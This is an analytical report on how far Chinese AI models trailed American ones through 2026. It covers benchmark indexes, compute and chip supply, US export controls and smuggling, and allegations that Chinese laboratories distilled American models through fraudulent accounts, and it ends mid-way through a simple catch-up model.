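Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* claims that the model "matches or approaches the strongest proprietary models" in coding, agentic work and knowledge. At first, independent results supported this. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, fourth in the world and three points behind the leader. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published at the end of September, had given both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon a score of 53.

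By December, Moonshot appeared to have fallen much further behind. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the model at 46 to 47 points, about 11 to 12 behind the leading closed models. Almost all of the change happened on 27 October, four days after the launch, when Artificial Analysis replaced its index with version 5, which scored the same models on different tests. New American releases therefore can't explain it. On the new version, K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. GPT-6 Astra went from two points below K3.1 Pro to eleven points above it.

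Artificial Analysis added two tests and revised three others. It also dropped GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks on which K3.1 Pro had come third, only 20 Elo points behind Opus 5.5. Four of the five new or revised tests account for nearly the whole 12-point gap, if the index is a plain weighted average of the scores:

| Test | Weight in the index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Contribution to the gap |
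|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research tasks) | 15% | 34% | 59% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | 37% | 68% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software projects) | 15% | 28% at most | 46% | at least 2.7 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (research-level physics) | 10% | 45% | 61% | 1.6 points |

Moonshot's weakness in science was visible before the index changed. In its own launch figures, which Franzen reproduces, K3.1 Pro scored 38% on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 63% for Opus 5.5 and 68% for GPT-6 Astra. The old index did not include that test.

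The result on expert questions is harder to interpret. On the original test, Humanity's Last Exam, K3.1 Pro scored 52% and Opus 5.5 scored 61%. On the revised set of 1,000 questions, K3.1 Pro's score fell by 15 points and Opus 5.5's rose by 7. K3.1 Pro could have learned some of the old questions in training, but the revision also changed the mix of questions, so the scores alone can't show whether that explains the drop.

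Version 5 is probably the better guide to general capability, because 60% of it relies on questions or answers that developers cannot see. Its scores still depend on how the index weights each subject. Science makes up a quarter of the index, and a buyer with no interest in science would care more about Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents on which K3.1 Pro scored 67% and beat every American model.

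American companies then extended their lead. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gave Google's new model 61 points on 18 November, placing it third behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. K3.1 Pro was therefore at least 14 points behind the leader, and the EconoTimes figure fits late October better than December. The gap had grown from 3 points to at least 14, with nine points of the increase due to the new index and at least two to new American models.

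Scores from different versions of this index are not comparable. Moonshot's successive flagships scored 67 in November 2025, 54 in April 2026, 57 in July and 55 in October, and the October score fell to 46 within a week. K3's score fell from 57 to 44 between July and October, although the model had not changed. Each model's gap to the leader on its launch day is more informative, and it was three points for K2.6, K3 and K3.1 Pro. By that measure, Moonshot kept pace with the American companies during 2026 but did not gain on them.

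EconoTimes also reports that K3.1 Pro reached the level of an American model "within 93 days". That is Raschka's figure for the lag on 3 December, and it comes from the Progress Index, a separate scale that Artificial Analysis uses to track capability over time. When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October, the lag was only 52 days. The lag measures how long ago American models reached the same level, so it could be that short despite a 12-point deficit if American models improved quickly in September and October.

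K3.1 Pro was also much better than K3 at hacking. On three new simulated networks, AISI found it comparable to Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, about four months before K3.1 Pro. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" at the four to seven months it estimated in July, although anyone can now download a model with much stronger hacking skills. Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's most capable model by then, so performing comparably to it does not mean parity with the American frontier.

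### Models that outsiders cannot test

All of these figures compare models that companies have released or at least shown to testers. Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both hold models far stronger than the ones they sell. Some models fall between released and withheld. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put a Google model at the top of the company's index while only selected users had access to it, so a comparison of publicly available models would have left it out.

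The effect on the lag depends on how long each side waits before releasing a model. If the leader holds its models for *h* months after they are ready and the follower holds its own for *k* months, then

lag between finished models = lag between releases + *h* − *k*.

Suppose a Chinese release comes five months after the American release it matches. If the American company had used its model internally for six weeks before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and the Chinese company had waited two weeks, the real lag would be about six months. The published five-month figure would be right if both had waited equally long.

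This correction works only for models that companies eventually release. If a company keeps its best model for internal use, the model doesn't appear in the public record, even if it speeds up the company's research or finds security flaws for its government. The unreleased models that American companies reportedly have suggest that the published figures understate the American lead, but outsiders know too little about Chinese internal models to say by how much. EconoTimes mentions a document attributed to DeepSeek that sets three tiers for releasing models, depending on how they compare with the best open-weight model and the global frontier. If the document is genuine, Chinese companies may also be withholding models.

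### The gap by date and measure

The table lists the main results in order. Where the measurer published only scores or release dates, the lag in months follows from those.

| Measure | Date | Chinese deficit | Measurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch index, average lag | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, open-weight models | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months | AISI |
| Epoch index, Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Almost 7 months | Epoch AI |
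| Epoch index, Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 5 months | Epoch AI |
| Nine benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
| Percentage gap, apparently on LiveBench | May and June 2026 | 9%, then 6% | Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews |
| Overall capability, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 3 points | Artificial Analysis |
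| Epoch index, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Simulated network attack, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Step 17 against 28.5, of 32 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Full code execution, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 0 tasks against 20, of 41 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Percentage gap, probably the same series | October 2026 | About 3% | Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily |
| Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 3 points on the old version, 12 on the new | Artificial Analysis |
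| Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | At least 14 points | Artificial Analysis |
| Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | About 4 months | AISI |

Only rows that use the same measure can show a trend. On Epoch AI's index, the lag at a major Chinese release fell from almost seven months in late 2025 to about five in the spring and summer of 2026. AISI found a similar fall in the lag in hacking ability, but no clear further narrowing between July and December. The table therefore supports the claim that Chinese models came a month or two closer between 2025 and mid-2026 and were usually about four to six months behind at release. The claim that the gap had shrunk to weeks holds at most for coding, office work and a few composite rankings around the date of a Chinese launch.

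## Which countries have the chips, power, money and people

Chinese AI models stayed within about half a year of the best American ones through most of 2026, but China is much further behind in the resources that companies need to build and run them. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and related reports, and from Stanford's AI Index, which CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* summarises. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022.

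| Input | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| Leading chip designer's output in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) | Epoch AI |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | CIW |
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | CIW |
| Share of the world's AI papers, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | CIW |

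### Installed compute

Epoch AI worked out national shares of compute from customs records, and China's 10% includes the chips it makes itself. Customs data are useful because almost every advanced AI chip passes through a packaging plant in Taiwan (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The same report puts the United States' share of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026 at 78%, so the gap is growing. China has 18% of the chips by number, but its chips are weaker on average.

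Other estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute run from 5% to 15%, mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, which would add about 3 percentage points. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts China's share at 15%, but its data covered only 10–20% of the world's total in March 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such figures for China as lower bounds, because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. Even at 15%, China would have a fifth as much compute as the United States.

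The gap in compute can also be measured in years. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If China's stock grew at that rate, it would reach the present American level in a little over two years, since 2.5^2.15 ≈ 7.2. China's share of owned compute has been falling, so two years is probably too short.

American compute is also more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71% of the world's total, by Epoch AI's count. The largest AI data centre in the world is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a bigger Chinese site, possibly used by ByteDance, that has 123,000 H100-equivalents and could have 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027, about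 a third of Colossus 2's present capacity.

### Chip output and quality

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which is two generations old. Adjusted for chip quality, Nvidia's output is about 26 times Huawei's.

Huawei's main problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that supply data quickly to a processor. Its leading chip in 2025 used South Korean memory and processors made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to exhaust its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026. Chinese factories also lack the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as TSMC does for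 Nvidia's newest chips. If Huawei had only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China produced that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

China has other chipmakers besides Huawei, and Huawei's chips are better suited to running models than these figures suggest. A chip running a model has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token, so memory speed can matter more than calculation speed. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, the version with the fastest memory. At that price, it moves as much data per dollar as Nvidia's B300. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips to answer users' requests, but has no plans to train on them. That is at least half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei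 to make in 2026, so the project depends heavily on how quickly Huawei can expand production.

The United States depends on foreign suppliers too. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips in AI data centres. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China supplies more than 5% of American chipmakers' equipment and materials and has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking needs. But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain as the United States.

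### What five times the compute buys

Compute still matters after a model is trained, because it determines how many copies can run at once. Suppose countries A and B have identical models, but A has five million H100-equivalents and B has one million. Each uses 40% of its compute to run the model and the rest for training and experiments. If one H100-equivalent can run ten copies, A can run 20 million copies and B 4 million.

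How much this helps A depends on the job. If *s* is the share of the time that extra copies cannot shorten, then a country with *n* times as many copies finishes

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

times as fast. Searching software for security holes divides easily among copies, so *s* is close to zero and A finishes in two days what takes B ten. A drug project that takes B 100 days might include 20 days of waiting for laboratory results. A would cut the other 80 days to 16 and finish in 36, which is 2.8 times as fast.

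B could keep up on one project by concentrating its resources. If it assigned half its copies to a project, A could match them with a tenth of its own. But B could run only two projects of that size at a time, while A could run ten. A could also run five times as many experiments on new models, so the two countries' models might not stay equal for long.

B could make up the difference if its model needed only a fifth as much compute for the same work. Chan told Congress that Chinese laboratories concentrate on this kind of efficiency, such as by activating only some of a model's parameters for each token, though American companies work on it too. National totals also overstate how much compute either side could quickly devote to a single purpose. Epoch AI points out that a large part of the world's AI compute isn't used by the leading AI laboratories.

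### Electricity, money and researchers

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but it needs some of the extra power to make up for less efficient chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of world AI compute at around 11% measured in gigawatts, but just over 5% measured in computing power. Both figures are based on Epoch AI's record of who owns the chips. Chinese data centres therefore seem to use about twice as much power as the world average for the same amount of computing.

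A shortage of chips will limit China's AI computing long before a shortage of electricity does. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the computing equipment at the Horinger site at 170 megawatts. At the same efficiency, all the AI chips that Huawei makes in 2026 would draw about 1.8 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of China's electricity supply.

Stanford's figures put American private investment in AI at 23 times China's, but they leave out state money. Chinese government guidance funds, which invest public money in companies, put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. CIW concludes that the two countries are considerably closer than the private figures suggest, but the state money narrows the gap only somewhat, because it was spread over 24 years at an average of less than $8 billion a year. Even if China had spent all of it in 2025, its total for that year would have been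 $196 billion, still well below American private investment.

The private figures also leave out what large companies spend on their own data centres, where the United States is again ahead. Chan testified that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. Chinese companies will find it hard to close this gap because China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

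China is strongest in people. It publishes more than twice as many AI papers as the United States, and it produced 41 of the 100 most cited in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. It also received 74% of the AI patents granted in 2024, although more than half of the citations in later patents are to American ones. Chan says up to half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese in 2022. Some of them work in American laboratories, so this is partly an American strength. But the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, so it may be losing that strength.

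### What the American export controls forbid

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines needed to make them. It added high-bandwidth memory to the restrictions in December 2024. In practice, the newest American chips cannot be sold to China, and weaker ones such as Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, used to refuse almost all applications for such licences, but in January 2026 it began to judge them case by case.

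Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. BIS (2026) says a new rule, which took effect on 19 November, will stop companies from using remote access to get around the restrictions on shipments. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to about 760 H100s, so the rule affects even quite small clusters.

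The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States. Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

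### Licensed sales and smuggling

The United States has approved far more AI chips for China than China has received. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licences that BIS granted to Nvidia and AMD between December 2025 and May 2026. If the companies had delivered all the chips, China would have gained about as much computing power as Huawei will produce in 2026. But the records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped". *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived.

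By then, much of the obstruction came from Beijing. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China let in its first H200s in August and required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter.

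Smugglers have probably brought in more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases account for most of that total. American prosecutors accuse employees at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and reporters found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported.

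Many smugglers are never caught, so Epoch AI also made two estimates of the total. One scales up the known cases, on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount each seems to sell. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's compute, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide because the detection rate is largely a guess, based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

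Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving. Nanos and colleagues estimate suspicious trade through Southeast Asia at about $11 billion or more in 2026. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which China may import freely, but many units cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests they are AI servers.

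### Did the controls slow China or speed up its chip industry?

Some evidence suggests that the controls slowed China. Huawei lacks the memory and SMIC lacks the lithography machines that the controls were meant to withhold, and Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute has fallen. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay.

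The opposing view is that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to stop buying American chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the controls to faster Chinese chip production and to Chinese laboratories' efficient open-weight models. According to Chan, Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese chips had 41% by 2025. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026.

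A growing market share is weak evidence that export controls have strengthened Chinese chipmakers, because they would gain share whenever Nvidia had to leave, even without making more chips. Huawei's output is growing, though, from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026. Export controls explain only part of that growth, because China has had a plan to lead in semiconductors since 2014 and Beijing's own limits on imports have also helped domestic chipmakers.

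Even if export controls were responsible for every chip Huawei makes, China would have less compute than it could have bought without them. A tenth of Nvidia's output in 2026 would be 2.3 million H100-equivalents, 2.6 times what Huawei will produce. So far, the controls have probably deprived China of more compute than they have led it to produce. This could change if Chinese factories overcome their problems with memory and lithography, but Epoch AI doesn't expect Huawei to catch up before 2030. Chan thinks the controls have slowed China in the near term but may speed up its chip industry in the longer run.

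The effect of export controls on Chinese models is harder to see. Chinese laboratories have stayed a few months behind with far less compute. Chan attributes this to efficiency, smuggling, chips rented abroad and distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs). The laboratories might have been closer without the controls, but there is no comparable case to test this against.

### Is any third country a peer?

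JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls AI "fundamentally a two-country race", and compute estimates support this. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train the frontier models in Epoch AI's database. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) puts China's share of the world's frontier AI compute at 15%, the European Union's at less than 5%, and the remaining countries' combined share at 5%. Those remaining countries include Britain, the Gulf states, Japan, South Korea and India, which together therefore have at most a third of China's share.

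France has the EU's best-known developer of general-purpose models, Mistral AI, but the EU as a whole has too little compute to match China. Britain is home to Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading laboratories, but an American company owns it and its models count as American. No British-owned company has anything comparable. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes the roles of Britain, Germany and Japan in AI computing as marginal.

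The Gulf states have money and energy, and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute has trained the Falcon family of models. But their data centres run mainly on American chips, and the November rule restored licence requirements for a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so the US government can limit how fast those data centres grow. Many of the chips in third countries also belong to American cloud companies, so a data centre in the Gulf or in Europe may add little to the compute that the host country controls.

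Japan, South Korea and India all have companies that train their own models, such as Preferred Networks, LG and Sarvam AI. None has had a model at the top of Epoch AI's index. South Korea has the strongest position of the three because Samsung and SK Hynix make the memory that Huawei lacks. South Korea also has more AI patents per person than any other country. Taiwan and the Netherlands have similar leverage, since TSMC makes most of the leading chips and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. These countries can limit what the United States or China can build, even though they have no model close to the frontier.

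Growth elsewhere may leave Europe further behind. Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe will have about 5% of the world's compute in 2031, China 15%, and all other countries except the United States 11%. Some of the large projects included in that 11% may never be finished.

Open-weight models add more to these countries' AI capabilities than their own models have. Any government that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro has a model as good as the best that China has published, and the developer cannot switch it off. The government can run the model on its own computers, keep its data in the country and adapt it to its own language. Chan reports that teams from Japan to Africa are already building on models from Alibaba and DeepSeek.

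A downloaded model still needs chips to run. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at four bits each, the precision Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking. That would fill the memory of ten Ascend 950DTs, and processing requests would take more. A ministry could afford that, but serving a whole economy would take many thousands of chips, which most countries would have to buy or rent from American companies. Downloading a model also doesn't give a country the compute and experience needed to train a successor. If Moonshot stopped publishing its models, a country that relied on them would keep the last one but fall further behind with each new release elsewhere.

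## How a follower catches up and what could reopen the gap

American companies have about seven times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, but their best models are only a few months ahead. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, writes that he and many other experts would have expected the margin over open models, most of them now Chinese, to grow. It hasn't, partly because a follower can learn from the leader instead of rediscovering everything. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides the capabilities of Chinese models into a part that comes from China's own compute, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models as tools.

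### How the leader's progress reaches others

Published research is the most open channel. Today's large language models are based on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. American companies now reveal much less about their best models, but Lambert writes that people in Silicon Valley accept that employees discuss the latest technical secrets with friends. Chinese laboratories deliberately build on one another's published work, and he thinks this lets new methods become standard there sooner.

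A follower can sometimes catch up just by knowing that something can be done. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning, but anyone could see that the approach worked. Four months later DeepSeek released R1 and described its method. A laboratory that knows which approach works can stop using compute on the alternatives, and the leader cannot sell a model without revealing that its approach works.

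Open weights let other companies study a model, train it further or use it to produce training data. Researchers in both countries once did much of this work on Meta's Llama models, and Lambert says Alibaba's Qwen has taken their place. Because the best American models are closed, open weights now mainly spread Chinese progress to other countries. Fortune (2026) reports that the American start-up Cursor used Kimi to help build a coding agent, and that Thinking Machines, also American, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, concludes that labs in each country borrow from the other.

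People carry unwritten knowledge, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a very large training run stable. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, for example, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Theft can supply what publications and former employees do not. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres while working with Chinese firms. Stealing the weights of the leader's best model would close the gap in models at once. The gap could reopen with the leader's next model, because the weights alone are not enough to build a successor.

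### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The developer sends the teacher many tasks, such as bugs to fix, and stores each task *x* with the teacher's answer, a series of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. Training then adjusts the student's parameters to make

log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + …

as large as possible, where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each token. The student learns to predict the teacher's answer one token at a time.

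Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs often takes less computation than reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A model that fails a task a thousand times learns little, and a success may yield only one score for thousands of tokens. A worked solution from the teacher shows the student what to write at every step. The teacher's reasoning is therefore more valuable than its final answers, and American companies try to hide it.

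A student model learns more when the teacher model assesses its attempts than when it copies the teacher's finished answers. When Alibaba trained smaller Qwen3 models on larger ones, copying answers produced a score of 55.0% on a mathematics competition. Having the teacher assess the student's attempts raised this to 74.4%, with about a tenth of the computing that reinforcement learning used. Alibaba could see the probabilities behind the teacher's answers because it owned the teacher, but a developer using a rival's model as a customer generally cannot.

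### The dispute over Chinese distillation

AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

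Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from internet addresses and other technical records, and that some of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed reported the accusation. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of similar conduct. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, puts the total for the four companies at more than 44.8 million exchanges, but warns that nobody has independently verified the counts.

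The exchanges contain little text compared with a model's training data. If each yielded 2,000 tokens, Moonshot would have collected about 7 billion tokens. It trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, over 2,000 times as many. Claude's answers therefore cannot have supplied most of a Kimi model's general knowledge. They could have mattered much more in the last stage of training, when developers teach a model to use tools and work as an agent. Anthropic says the laboratories targeted those skills.

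*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published in September by three American government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, makes a much stronger claim. It names six companies and describes distillation as the "critical core" of their model development. Some of its dates don't fit. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1.

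The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, had made the same accusation in July, according to Chow (2026) in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Moonshot denies it and says K3's improvement came from original work on its architecture, not from distilling existing models, according to the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. In 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, the Moonshot employee Randy Xia points out that Fable came out on 1 July, about two weeks before K3, and jokes that building a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record.

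Xia's argument counts against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable, because training so large a model takes much longer than two weeks. It doesn't rule out adding Fable's answers near the end of training. Anthropic says MiniMax once moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Moonshot may also have had more than two weeks, because *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) dates Fable's release to early June, 114 days after mid-February.

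There is little public evidence that Moonshot distilled Fable. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers criticised the lack of it. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center attributes much of K3's success to talent, infrastructure and resources. The evidence is slightly better for an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, which sometimes referred to itself as Claude, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. That suggests its training data included Claude's answers, but they could have come from conversations users had posted online.

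China's Ministry of Commerce also rejects the accusations and says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, according to the translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Thinking Machines' use of Kimi K2.5 supports the claim about American companies. But Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic forbids what it accuses the Chinese laboratories of doing.

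Some Chinese laboratories probably trained on American models' outputs, a practice called distillation, but how much it helped them is far less certain. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because its effect is plausibly large and American companies could do something about it. Interconnects AI's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that restricting distillation will not decide the balance between open and closed models. Lambert expects distillation to become less important because models now learn more from their own attempts at tasks, through reinforcement learning, than from a teacher model.

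### Chinese efficiency methods

Chinese laboratories also get more out of each chip. 佘 names four methods behind K3:

- The MuonClip optimiser changes how training adjusts the model's parameters, so that the model learns more from the same data without the run becoming unstable.
- Kimi Delta Attention reduces the cost of long texts. In an ordinary model, each token is compared with every earlier one, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Kimi Delta Attention instead updates a summary of fixed size, which makes the cost only ten times as high. K3 combines the two.
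- Attention Residuals let each layer of the network choose which earlier layers to draw on, instead of receiving the sum of them all.
- Stable LatentMoE divides parts of the network into many "experts" and activates only a few for each token, so most of the 2.8 trillion parameters are idle at any moment.

Z.ai makes a similar claim for GLM-5.4, which it released in November. It says a new design lets the model, which has 750 billion parameters, perform as well as models with two to three trillion.

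These methods support Moonshot's account, since a company can't copy an optimiser from a chatbot's answers. But they don't rule out distillation, because a laboratory can improve its architecture and also train on a rival's outputs. When a Chinese laboratory publishes an efficient method, American companies with more chips can use it too, so any advantage it gives China may not last.

### The quiet months before Kimi K3.1 Pro

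For about three months after K3, Chinese companies released only "Flash" models, which favour speed and low cost, while American companies released several flagships. Anthropic had recently strengthened its defences against distillation, and 佘 writes that many people therefore took the lack of Chinese flagships as proof that Chinese progress had depended on copying. 佘 called Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October the most direct counterexample.

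Neither conclusion follows. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), so a three-month gap was not unusual. K3.1 Pro is also a weak counterexample. Franzen describes it as K3 with further training, so it would have kept anything K3 had learned from American models.

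The defences may not have stopped distillation either. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation, begun in the first week of July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked part of the operation to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence. K3.1 Pro does show that Moonshot could still improve a model while American companies were tightening access.

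A new model trained from scratch would be a better test. Z.ai planned to release one, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the project told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. This is the most direct sign so far that Chinese laboratories relied on distillation, though it comes from a single anonymous source.

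### A simple model of catching up

The economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed in 1966 that a follower adopts new technology faster the further behind it is, because there is more left to adopt. The version here adds the follower's own research. It is an illustration, and all its numbers except the leader's pace are assumptions.

Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year, the recent pace on Epoch AI's index. The follower gains 9 points a year by its own work and also closes a fraction *k* of the gap *G* each year. The gap then grows at a yearly rate of

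14 − (9 + *kG*) = 5 − *kG*.

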